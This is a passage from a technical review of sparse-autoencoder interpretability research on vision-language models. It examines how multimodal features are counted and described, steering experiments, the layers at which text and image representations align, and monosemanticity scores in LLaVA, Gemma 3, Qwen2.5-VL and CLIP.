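*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) used the same top-five method with masks to describe features from the image encoders of two other models, Google's Gemma 3 and the open model InternVL3. The average overlaps were 0.21 and 0.22, close to Zhang's. As a stricter test, an image generator then drew pictures from each description. A generated picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did 72% of the time for Gemma 3 and 77% for InternVL3, compared with 50% by chance. These are different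 models with much smaller dictionaries, but the result suggests that an overlap of about 0.2 can occur with descriptions that often fail to predict what else will activate a feature.

Masking inactive patches can keep the describing model from being misled by an active patch's surroundings, but it can also remove helpful context. Ferrando and colleagues looked at 300 features for which two ways of writing descriptions had given very different overlaps. With inactive patches blacked out, the model mistook a background feature, such as one for branches, for an animal in 6% to 8% of cases, compared with more than 40% when the whole picture stayed visible and a heatmap marked the active area. For Gemma 3, however, descriptions from heatmaps did better on the generated pictures, at 79% against 72%.

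### Features without a description

Zhang and colleagues instructed the describing model to reply that it could not produce a description if it saw no meaningful pattern or only a few scattered spots. Without a description, there is nothing to outline and the feature belongs to none of the six categories, so the table's averages presumably exclude it.

That omission matters because most of the features had no description. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) used the same procedure as a baseline in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* and counted 1,391 visual descriptions among the 5,000 features, or 28%. If people would accept three-quarters of these, about 21% of the 5,000 features have an acceptable visual description. A reader who saw only the agreement figure might think the share was 75%.

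Some of the other 72% may respond only to text, in which case a good procedure should find no visual pattern. Others may be dead, or may respond to things the images did not include. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their image collection was too small and that they may have wrongly classified some features as inactive.

### One description from images and one from text

Lanza and colleagues kept the dictionary, the 5,000 features and the use of a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model to describe them, but added text to the samples, each of which consisted of an image, a question and an answer. For each feature, they averaged the activation separately over the image patches and the text tokens, then picked the five samples with the highest image average and the five with the highest text average.

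The describing model received these two sets in separate prompts. The prompt for the image description contained the five images, with inactive patches blacked out, and their questions and answers. The prompt for the text description contained the five texts, with the active tokens marked, and the unmasked images. The model could also reply that there was no visual concept or no textual concept.

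If a feature had both descriptions, the researchers used the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model from Google, to convert each description into a vector. They called the feature multimodal if the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeded 0.8 in both models. Otherwise they assigned the feature to whichever kind of input its description matched better. The results were:

| Label | Features | Share of the 5,000 examined | Share of the 2,893 labelled |
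|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 2,291 | 45.8% | 79.2% |
| Visual | 470 | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| Multimodal | 132 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| None | 2,107 | 42.1% | – |

Multimodal features therefore make up 2.6% of all the features examined, or 4.6% of those with a label. The larger figure is better for describing features known to mean something, and the smaller for estimating the chance that a feature picked at random from this set is multimodal.

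The text descriptions were about as good as those for text-only models, scoring 0.78 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing. There is less evidence about the image descriptions. Lanza and colleagues used CLIP to rank all the descriptions by how well they matched a feature's five images, with the inactive patches blurred instead of blacked out. The feature's own description came first 45% of the time and in the top five 79% of the time, compared with 15% and 31% for Zhang's procedure.

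Part of this improvement may come from the test itself. The researchers used the same images to write the descriptions and to test them. Their method also produced only about half as many visual descriptions, so if they ranked each method's descriptions only against one another, there were fewer wrong descriptions to rank above the right one. And because the scene is still recognizable when the background is blurred, a description of the whole scene may match better than a description of the active patches.

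The number of features with visual descriptions also depends heavily on the procedure. Judging from the counts, the new method gave visual descriptions to between 602 and 719 of the 5,000 features (12% to 14%), depending on how the researchers' rule divided the features whose two descriptions disagreed. Zhang's method gave them to 28%. Both methods used the same dictionary, so the difference must come from the prompts, the added text and the choice of images. Lanza and colleagues argue that their smaller set is more accurate, and the ranking results give this some support.

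### How the count depends on the threshold

Only 249 features had both descriptions, so no choice of threshold could make more than 5.0% of the 5,000 multimodal. Within that limit, the count varies almost tenfold:

| Similarity required | Multimodal features | Share of the 5,000 | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 223 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 132 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 0.90 | 23 | 0.5% | 9% |

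Lanza and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.80 as a compromise between finding many features and requiring the descriptions to agree closely. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because they did not base it on people's judgments of which pairs of descriptions meant the same thing. Collecting those judgments for the 249 pairs would take an afternoon and would provide a measured basis for the cut-off.

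The count of 249 features with both text and image descriptions does not depend on the threshold. It is lower than the 300 to 350 or so expected if the two kinds of description were independent, so features with one kind were somewhat less likely than others to have the other. The count is lower even though dead features, which have neither kind, would on their own push it above what chance predicts. By this method, at least, features in this layer tend to specialise in either text or images.

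### Why the true share could be higher

A feature counts as multimodal only if the describing model finds a pattern twice, each time from five samples. It may miss a real pattern if one or two of the five are unusual. The samples came from the first 15% of the LLaVA-NeXT data (roughly 117,000 entries), which might include plenty of text about a rare subject but no picture of it. A feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge would then look purely textual. Both studies relied on a describing model from 2024, and a stronger one might recognise patterns that it missed.

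Averaging over patches makes features for small things harder to identify. Suppose a feature has an activation of 50 on two patches that show a wristwatch in one picture, and 2 on 100 patches of blank wall in another. The averages over 576 patches are 0.17 and 0.35, so the wall ranks higher. Lanza and colleagues also told the describing model to ignore images with only a few bright spots, so it could disregard the watch even if that picture made the top five. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in the early layers of image models often fire on a few patches or just one. This makes the top images uninformative, so the paper shows the top patches instead. The problem may be milder in a late layer of a language model, but neither LLaVA study tested this. Long answers could dilute text activations in the same way.

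The dictionary's training data may matter too. Each image contributes at least 576 tokens, usually far more than its question and answer. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of another LLaVA model, found it essential to balance image and text tokens when training a dictionary to capture both. If one kind dominates, training rewards the autoencoder less for learning features that serve both.

Textual features outnumber visual ones almost five to one among the labelled features, so the labels give little sign of an imbalance towards images. But many visual features may be hard to name. Zhang and colleagues found many features for simple colours, shapes and patterns that were highly active on most images. On a picture of a happy scene, the feature for happiness ranked only 78th by activation, behind many of these. Some of the 2,107 unlabelled features could be of this kind.

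The similarity rule excludes some features that respond to related things in text and images. If a feature's images show pans and stoves and its texts are about following a recipe, the descriptions might be "kitchen equipment" and "cooking instructions". A person might say both are about cooking, but their similarity could fall below 0.8. The 117 features that had both descriptions but failed the test probably include some like this.

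A looser test on an older model, LLaVA 1.5, found much more sharing of features between images and text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of features for pictures of an ImageNet class with the most active 1% for text about the same class, and found consistent overlap for most of the classes examined. This test doesn't require anyone to describe the features, so it can pick up those that Lanza's method misses. But it could also pick up features that respond to almost everything, and the experiment was exploratory, so it doesn't provide a competing estimate of the share of multimodal features.

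### Why the true share could be lower

The two descriptions are not independent, because the describing model could see both the images and the questions and answers each time. Lanza and colleagues told it to give the text only marginal weight when describing the pattern in the images, and to avoid using the images when describing the pattern in the texts, but models don't always follow such instructions exactly. Suppose a feature fires on patches of water and on the word "kayak", and all five questions are about kayaking. The model might write "kayaking" for the images because of the questions. The two descriptions would then match, although the model would have written "water" if it had seen only the images.

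The detection and fuzzing scores partly address this for text, because the researchers used them to check that images had not biased the text descriptions. They ran no equivalent test of image descriptions on new pictures. Repeating the count without the extra text would show how much that text matters.

A feature's two descriptions can also match even when it fires on words that don't clearly fit them. Lanza and colleagues give a multimodal example described as "breakfast food". In its top texts, the feature fires on "eggs", "bacon" and "sausages", but also on "and", "of", "over" and a comma. These may all come from sentences about making breakfast, in which case the feature tracks the topic and not the food words. Still, these are the strongest examples, and weaker ones could be less clear.

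Similar vectors do not guarantee similar meanings either. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that text encoders place their vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a clearly positive cosine similarity, the size of which depends on the encoder. CLIP has the same tendency. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024), the names of object classes were unexpectedly close to a long list of mostly unrelated names, while their similarity to matching pictures peaked at only about 0.25.

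It is unclear how much this inflates the count. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average similarity of around 0.3 between two images or two captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The threshold of 0.8 is far higher, and requiring ALIGN to agree gives some further protection. But feature descriptions are short phrases, often about similar scenes, and "a tennis match" and "a baseball game" may well be closer than two random captions. Lanza and colleagues do not report how often descriptions of two different features would pass their test. The 117 pairs that failed limit how many of the 249 can be mismatched. If 5% of mismatched pairs passed at 0.80, chance could account for at most about six of the 132 features. If 30% passed, it could account for up to about 50.

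Lettering in images is another possible source of false positives. Among the first 5,000 features, according to Zhang and colleagues, one responds to the word "Barcelona" on street signs and another to the word "Los" on traffic signs. If such a feature also fires on the same word in a question, its descriptions will match and it will count as multimodal, even if it never responds to a picture of Barcelona. Another feature responds both to pictures of people eating and to the word "hungry" written in an image. The count does not separate pictures with lettering from those without, so some of the 132 may respond only to a word, whether it is typed or shown in a picture, and not to images of what it refers to.

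This autoencoder was trained on both text and image tokens, so some of its features may combine text and image directions that the model represents separately. This concern applies less to Anthropic's bridge feature, which came from an autoencoder trained only on text.

### What steering adds

If a feature represents one concept across text and images, activating it should make the model write about that concept. Lanza and colleagues tested this with one textual, one visual and one multimodal feature. They set each feature's activation to 60, about 20 times the average, and asked the model for a story about a person, with and without an image in the prompt. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, and the changes were generally larger when the prompt included an image. One feature of each kind is too few to compare the kinds.

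Zhang and colleagues also steered the model by activating each of 100 object features while asking what it saw in a plain white picture. Only 11 changed the answer. They used GPT-4 to rate how relevant selected steered outputs were to the feature, and the average was 6.4 out of 10, compared with 2.0 for a random selection. A feature's visual description can therefore be accurate even if activating the feature has little visible effect on what the model writes, at least with this prompt and steering strength.

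Some effects were also unexpected. The feature for eating and "hungry" turned a story about Alice and Bob into one about greed, which is at least a related idea. But a feature that responded to pictures of chairs produced a story about a chairman. This suggests that the feature affects the model's output partly through the word "chair" and not only through the object. If that feature also fired on "chairman" in text, a description based on images would have missed it.

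### The replication on COCO

Lanza and colleagues repeated the count for the first 1,000 features with questions about photographs from COCO:

| Data | Textual | Visual | Multimodal | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 639 | 85 | 19 | 257 |
| COCO | 537 | 57 | 9 | 397 |

The proportions are broadly similar in both datasets, with textual features by far the most common and multimodal ones rare. The multimodal share of all 1,000 features fell from 1.9% to 0.9%, but the counts are small enough that chance could explain the drop. The total number of labels also fell, by too much for chance to explain. One likely reason is that the dictionary was trained on the LLaVA-NeXT data, so some of its features may have few good examples in COCO.

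These totals do not show whether the nine features labelled multimodal on COCO are among the 19 labelled multimodal on LLaVA-NeXT. If most are, the label describes something fairly stable about a feature. If few are, the label depends largely on which pictures and questions the researchers used, and a single run would be a poor way to find individual multimodal features even if it got the overall share about right.

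The appendix also shows that the count may not extend to the whole dictionary. If the 5,000 features were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the multimodal share would be 2.2% to 3.1%, which would mean roughly 3,500 multimodal features among all 131,072. However, 64% of the first 1,000 features were textual, compared with 41% of the next 4,000, which is too large a gap to arise by chance in samples of this size. Features in a dictionary are normally in arbitrary order, which would make the first 5,000 nearly as good as a random sample. Either the order is not arbitrary here or the two counts differed in some detail of the method, and in both cases the multimodal share among the remaining 126,072 features could lie well outside that interval.

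## Human ratings of features across the layers of a LLaVA model

Lanza and colleagues counted the 132 multimodal features in a single layer of the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, so their count can't show how sharing between text and images changes across layers. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) compared five layers of the 7-billion-parameter version and had people, rather than a language model, judge the features.

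The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the model's 32 layers. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 features. Five are active on an average token, compared with 256 active features in the dictionary that Lanza and colleagues used. The researchers trained the autoencoders on a mix of 1.5 billion image and text tokens from captioned images.

### What the raters found

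For each feature or neuron, a rater saw examples from every tenth of its activation range, with images and texts shown separately. The rater either marked the unit as uninterpretable or wrote one interpretation for the images and one for the texts. The unit counted as multimodal if the rater said the two matched. This test is broader than Lanza's because the examples included weak activations.

Raters found both features and neurons highly interpretable at every layer, and features only slightly more so. The share they judged multimodal rose with depth for both features and neurons. Far more neurons than features responded only to text. Rajaram and colleagues chart the shares at each layer but don't give the numbers.

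The small gap between features and neurons is surprising, since Bricken and colleagues' rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron in their one-layer language model. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that neurons in the LLaVA model are unusually good units for describing image information. But a lenient rating standard could also produce a small gap, because the ratings can't differ much if nearly every feature and neuron passes.

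The sample was also small. The researchers appear to have drawn 25 features and 50 neurons from each layer, but that would make 375 units, and they report a total of 250. With 25 features per layer, even a doubling, say from 5 multimodal features at layer 8 to 10 at layer 24, could easily arise by chance. The rise is more credible because it appears in both features and neurons. The researchers do not say how many raters took part or how often they agreed.

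### Replacing the activity with its reconstruction

Rajaram and colleagues also tested how much of the model's activity the features capture. They replaced the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and had the model answer questions about images from three standard benchmarks. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced the activity at only the image tokens. Replacing it at every token reduced accuracy almost to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

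They attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the training data, mostly captions with simple instructions, and the more complicated multiple-choice questions. In support of this, the reconstructions did about as well on held-out captions as those of text-only autoencoders do on text. Five active features per token may also be too few to represent the wording of a complicated question. Whatever the cause, the features that raters found interpretable leave out information the model needs to answer these questions.

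The good result for image tokens may also be less impressive than it looks. In another experiment, the researchers set the activity of all image tokens to zero at a single layer. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence. If the model no longer uses the image tokens after that point, even a poor reconstruction of them would do little harm there.

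### Steering with directions from images and from text

A linear classifier trained on the average activity of the image tokens could identify an image's ImageNet class about as well as classifiers trained on the outputs of some dedicated image models. To test whether the model uses this information, Rajaram and colleagues subtracted the average activity for images of one class from the average for another, and added the difference to every image token. They did this for 50 random pairs of classes. GPT-4o mini scored how far the model's answers moved towards the new class and how coherent they remained, and human judges largely agreed with its scores.

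These directions changed what the model described, often in a way that fitted the original picture. When the researchers showed the model a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered it towards "pizza", it described a picnic. It described a live chicken as a roast chicken at medium strength and as a pizza at high strength. Steering worked best in the early and middle layers.

The researchers then tried to steer the image tokens with directions taken from text. One method took the vectors the model uses to score each class name as a possible next word. The other ran the class names through the model as text and took the resulting activations at the chosen layer. Neither worked better than a random direction.

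Rajaram and colleagues find this unsurprising, because image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers, after the model has stopped using them to write its description. The evidence that it has stopped comes from the experiment with zeroed tokens, but the coherence score used there mainly reflects whether the text is well formed, and a model can write fluently about the wrong object. The weaker effect of steering in late layers is better evidence. Their explanation also doesn't explain why text directions fail in the early layers, where image directions work well. The simplest explanation is that this model represents a pictured object and its written name along largely different directions in those layers.

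Text directions can affect how other models process images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) steered several multimodal models with directions taken from the text-only language models they are built on. This raised accuracy by up to 7.3% on questions about spatial relations and by up to 3.3% on counting. These directions represent general skills, though, and improving a model's counting is different from making it see a particular object, such as a pizza.

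### Twenty features in place of one direction

Rajaram and colleagues searched for small sets of features whose weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as a steering vector that turns one class into another. Fewer than 100 features gave a close match, and about 20 reproduced most of the steering effect. If each concept had exactly one feature, about two should have been enough. Neurons approximated the steering vectors less well, and random directions were much harder to approximate with features. Features with positive weights responded to images of the new class, and those with negative weights to images of the old one.

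This does not show that the model needs 20 features to represent pizza. The direction is a difference between two averages, so some of the features belong to the class the researchers were removing. An average over photographs of pizza also includes whatever usually appears with it, such as plates and tables. One feature in these dictionaries responds to crust and baked goods, a clear concept that covers only part of a pizza.

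Still, a single interpretable feature may capture only a small part of what the model represents about an object. If 20 orthogonal features contributed equally to a direction, each would have a cosine similarity of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with that direction. Steering with one of them would reproduce much less of the effect than steering with all 20.

In a less successful test, the researchers altered the pixels of images just enough to make the model name a different class. They hoped a few relevant features would explain the new answer, but hundreds of features changed, and those that changed most seemed unrelated to the new class.

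### Late alignment and early alignment

Other work also suggests that representations of text and images converge late in the model. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B and trained only the matrix between them. The language model did not change, so they could apply existing dictionaries trained on its activations on text. At each layer, they measured how well these dictionaries reconstructed the image tokens and how many features were active. After filtering out very common features, they also had GPT-4o judge whether the description of any of the three most active ones matched something in the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26.

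Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dispute this. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and generated images from the model's representations of words:

1. They ran a word such as "Jupiter" through the model, took its activity at one layer, and subtracted the average for 100 other words.
2. They started with a plain grey image and repeatedly adjusted it so that its activity at the same layer, minus that of the grey image, pointed in the word's direction.
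3. They showed the finished image to GPT-5 ten times and asked for a one-word guess, usually with a hint such as "What animal is in the image?"

An unrestricted search tends to find patterns that affect only the model it was run on, so the researchers built each image from components at many resolutions and added random shifts and noise during the search. GPT-5 was not used in the search, so if it recognises Jupiter, the word's direction must have led to an image that looks like Jupiter to another model too.

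The researchers tested more than 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Recognition fell almost to zero at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. InternVL 3 8B, tested only on animals, showed no such drop, so the drop may be specific to Gemma.

Some of these rates are weaker evidence because the categories are small. With the hint, GPT-5 would name the right season about a quarter of the time by guessing, since there were only four. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5, but there were only ten animals, so each one accounts for ten percentage points.

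Many of the generated images here also contain the written word for the concept, or a description of it, instead of a picture. The researchers did not count how many. When GPT-5 recognised objects and cities without a hint, it often did so by reading this text. However, the images of animals do look like animals, so reading cannot explain the whole result.

The search found no aligned representations of famous people or nationalities at any layer. This does not prove that the representations are unaligned, since the search may have been flawed. But most of the evidence for early alignment concerns familiar kinds of things, such as dogs and elephants, rather than named individuals.

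### Whether the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what each method subtracts. Wybitul and colleagues subtract one average from the word's activity and a separate baseline from the image's, which cancels any constant difference between text and images. Suppose a word's vector is (10, 0, 1) and a matching image's vector is (0, 10, 1), where the first number marks text, the second marks images and the third represents the concept. Their cosine similarity is 1/101, or about 0.01, but it rises to 1 after subtracting (10, 0, 0) from the word's vector and (0, 10, 0) from the image's. A dictionary trained only on text would reconstruct the image vector poorly because text vectors lack its large second component, even though the third component is the same in both. Venhoff and colleagues could therefore measure poor alignment in a layer where Wybitul and colleagues measured good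 alignment.

How many image tokens seem interpretable also depends on what they are compared with. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens with the activity of words in about three million captions, taken from several layers of the language model. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the token's part of the picture. On average across 15 models, 68% of image tokens had a fitting match. The share fell to 32% with the model's input word vectors and 24% with its output vectors.

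Even before the first layer of the language model, image tokens tended to be closest to text representations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This helps explain the late alignment, because a dictionary trained on text at layer 1 captures how the model represents words at that stage, while the image tokens already resemble words the model has processed in context.

These numbers also depend on details of the method. Krojer and colleagues first reported that only about a third of image tokens were interpretable in the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. In November 2026, they found that a few word vectors had been the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they corrected for this, roughly 50% to 80% of image tokens were interpretable at all layers in that model and two others.

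Text directions failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT, which is harder to reconcile with alignment in the early layers. Each direction was the difference between two class names, so anything common to all text should have cancelled out. If the word "pizza" and a picture of a pizza shared a direction in those layers, adding that direction to the image tokens should have had some effect.

One possibility is that the text and image directions overlap only slightly. If their cosine similarity is 0.2, steering with the text direction moves the activity only a fifth as far towards the image concept as steering with the image direction at the same strength, and most of the change is in other directions. Raising the strength fivefold to compensate might make the output incoherent. A search over images avoids this problem because it can keep adjusting the picture as long as the similarity increases, and a small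 overlap may be enough to guide it.

Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT also use different language models and image encoders and had different training, so alignment in the early layers may be stronger in Gemma. Running both tests on the same model would distinguish these explanations. For now, the results are compatible if some directions overlap in the early layers while most individual features there still respond to only one kind of input.

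### Does sharing always rise with depth?

The rise that Rajaram's raters found does not appear in every model. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained autoencoders on four layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Language models described each feature's images and texts separately, then judged whether the two descriptions were consistent. For the ordinary TopK autoencoder, the results were:

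| Layer | Features with both descriptions | Share of these that were consistent | Consistent features as a share of all described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% |

The last column is the product of the two before it and comes closest to what Rajaram's raters called multimodal. It stays roughly flat, falling slightly after layer 10. The first column of percentages shows why responding to both images and text is not enough to make a feature multimodal in this sense. For example, one feature from a modified autoencoder in the same study responded to pictures of pugs and to the unrelated word "umpire".

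A share of 20% to 25% is also far above the 2.6% that Lanza and colleagues found. Agreement was more likely in Liao and colleagues' study because they counted any consistency score above zero and their texts were captions written for the same images. Their description procedure was also better at finding visual patterns. At layer 5, one feature responded to texts about Big Ben and to pictures of an ornate clock tower. A single model summarising the masked pictures directly found nothing in common between them, but two models found the tower when one described each picture and the other summarised the descriptions. Lanza's procedure resembles the direct one, so it could have missed such multimodal features.

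The trend with depth may depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Liao's modified autoencoder, which encourages each feature to cover one coherent region of an image, reduced the share of features with both descriptions at layer 10 from 77% to 48%. Rajaram's dictionaries, which have five active features per token instead of 256, could differ at least as much.

Some other measures do show more sharing in later layers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describe dictionaries trained on a language model and then adapted to its multimodal version. When the new data included image tokens, the features' directions changed most in the early layers. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares separately trained vision and language models by checking whether the items closest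 to an image in one model match those closest to its caption in the other. Alignment appears in later layers by this measure too. But two models can represent the same things as similar without sharing any directions, so this result is weak evidence about individual features.

### Overlap in LLaVA 1.5 and features in image models

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found an overlap between text and pictures in LLaVA 1.5, but it depends on what they compared. For the text, they asked the model a question such as "What is a clock?" without an image, and for the picture, they showed it a clock, asked for a description, and recorded the features active in its response.

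The second half of the comparison therefore used the model's answer rather than the image tokens. An answer about a clock could activate the same features as a definition of a clock even if no feature responded to both text and image tokens. The overlap shows that the model ends up with similar activity whether the subject comes from a question or a picture, but not that its features are multimodal.

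Olson and colleagues also studied DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and their count there is evidence of how typical clean features are. For each feature, they took all the ImageNet classes that activated it and found the smallest category containing them in a standard hierarchy of concepts. They then calculated what share of that category's classes activated the feature. For example, a whale feature scores 1 if it responds to every class of whale and to nothing else.

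Across all 40 layers, only 479 of 491,520 features (about 0.1%) scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions. The last layer examined in detail had 90 features that each perfectly matched a category of several classes, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments or warships. Many lower-scoring features may be clean in ways this test cannot detect, since ImageNet has no classes for textures, colours or parts shared by many kinds of object.

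## Features in CLIP and similar image-text encoders

CLIP's training pulls the vector of a photograph towards the vector of its caption, so features that respond to both images and text should be easier to find in its output space than inside a language model. CLIP can only match a picture of a dog to the word "dog" if their vectors point the same way, whereas LLaVA can use separate directions for the two as long as both lead to the right answer. Yet sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's output mostly learn separate features for images and text, and researchers disagree about whether this split comes from CLIP or from the autoencoder.

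### A score for how alike a feature's images are

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, studied images only. They wanted to measure how clean a feature is without labels or written descriptions. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the feature responds to both:

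$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled so that the lowest activation is 0 and the highest is 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images n and m in a separate image model, usually DINOv2.

Suppose three images activate a feature at 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and no other image activates it:

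| Images | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| Total | 0.98 | | 0.764 |

The score is 0.764 / 0.98, or 0.78. An unweighted average would be 0.47, so the weakly activating third image hardly counts. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, which would give 0.25. But the paper reports scores as high as 1.00, which are only realistic if the sum is divided by the total weight.)

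To check the score against human judgment, the researchers showed people two grids of 16 images, each containing the images that most activated one feature or neuron. They asked which grid's images were more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of grids, from 71 people in total, and the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, barely better than guessing, when the two grids' scores differed by less than 0.1. When they differed by more than 0.8, it was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix.

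The researchers chose pairs of features so that small and large differences in score were about equally common. Judging from the spread of scores, two features drawn at random from a dictionary would typically differ by only about 0.2, and people agreed with the score on roughly two-thirds of pairs with that difference. The score therefore separates very clean features from very mixed ones well, but is much less reliable for ranking typical features.

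### The effect of width and sparsity

The team trained autoencoders on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs, at four layers and at the output. Its preferred type, a Matryoshka autoencoder, must also be able to rebuild the vector using only the earliest features in the dictionary, which pushes broad concepts to the front. At CLIP's output, with about 20 features active per image, the results were:

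| Features in the dictionary | Average score | Best score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 1,536 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 72% |
| 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74% |
| 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 78% |
| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78% |

The paper's main table shows only the best feature's score in each dictionary, which gives a very different impression from the average. The best score tends to rise with dictionary width, partly because there are more features to choose from. A perfect 1.00 requires the activating images to have practically identical DINOv2 embeddings, which could happen if a feature fires on only two near-duplicate photographs. Beyond about 3,000 features, the average score falls, although the number of features above any given score keeps rising.

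Sparsity had a larger effect. In the dictionary of 768 features, allowing only one active feature per image raised the average score to 0.37, but the dictionary then explained 31% of the variance. With 50 active features, it explained 75%, and the average score fell to 0.07.

Measured with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the average score for the 3,072 features is 0.62. CLIP gives even unrelated images a similarity of about 0.48, so this score is not directly comparable to the 0.23 from DINOv2. On either measure, the average feature's score is only about a fifth to a quarter of the way from the score of a random set of images to that of a set of identical ones.

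The score is higher for narrow concepts, so a clear feature can still score low. A feature that responded to every animal and nothing else would score poorly, because whales and beetles look very different. In a dictionary trained on photographs of plants and animals, the three earliest and broadest features averaged 0.06, and the last group averaged 0.24.

### The comparison with neurons

CLIP's own units scored about 0.01 at every layer. Even in a dictionary no wider than CLIP's output, about 90% of features scored higher than these units. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparse training separates concepts even without more units.

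This comparison is not entirely fair, because an ordinary unit has some value on every image. After rescaling, a typical image might have an activation of 0.5. A pair of typical images would then have a quarter of the weight of the strongest possible pair, and 50,000 test images form more than a billion pairs. Together, the typical pairs outweigh the few that activate the unit most. A unit whose top images all showed spiders would still score about 0.01, so the score could not have detected neurons like those that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP by looking at top images. All the units also score almost the same, which suggests that the measure is not picking up differences between them.

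Most of the units are also residual-stream coordinates, not neurons in the strict sense. The features are more selective than these coordinates, but the experiment does not show that they are more selective than neurons.

### Steering LLaVA through its image encoder

LLaVA receives images through CLIP, so changing a feature in CLIP should change what LLaVA describes. Pach and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 features near the end of CLIP's image encoder, inserted it into LLaVA without changing the language model, and set one feature to a chosen value on every image token.

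When the model was given a plain white picture and asked for a love poem, raising a feature for pencils made the poem mention properties of pencils and eventually only pencils. Lowering a feature for knives made the model describe the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then omit them, while still mentioning the strawberries beside them.

In a larger test, researchers steered each of the first 1,000 features and asked for a one-word description of the white picture. They used CLIP to measure how well the word matched the feature's top images. The average similarity rose from 0.21 to 0.26, compared with 0.28 for correct pairs of photographs and class names and 0.19 for random pairs.

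This is good evidence that many of these features influence LLaVA's answers in a way that fits their images. But the first 1,000 features in a Matryoshka dictionary are among the broadest, so they are not a random sample. An average also doesn't show how many features worked. In Zhang and colleagues' similar test on LLaVA-NeXT, most features did not work.

The experiment also does not show that the pencil feature is multimodal. LLaVA's language model has learned to turn CLIP's image vectors into words, so it can write "pencil" in response to a feature that never receives text. The monosemanticity score cannot show this either, because it compares only images, and a feature could score 1.00 without responding to any caption. The score also does not identify what the images have in common, which could be an object, a background or some lettering, and it does not measure how often the feature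 fails to activate when its concept is present.

Researchers have since extended or replaced the score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) rewrites the calculation so that it no longer needs a table of every pair of images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a measure that needs no outside model. Liao and colleagues scored features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on images and text, and got about 0.5 for images and 0.87 for text. They take this as a sign that visual concepts are harder to separate, but unrelated texts may simply score as more similar to each other than unrelated images do. Even high scores on both would not show that a feature's images and texts are about the same thing.

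### Separate features for images and text

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on vectors from CLIP, Google's later encoders SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and Apple's AIMv2. They used 600,000 vectors for pictures and captions from COCO.

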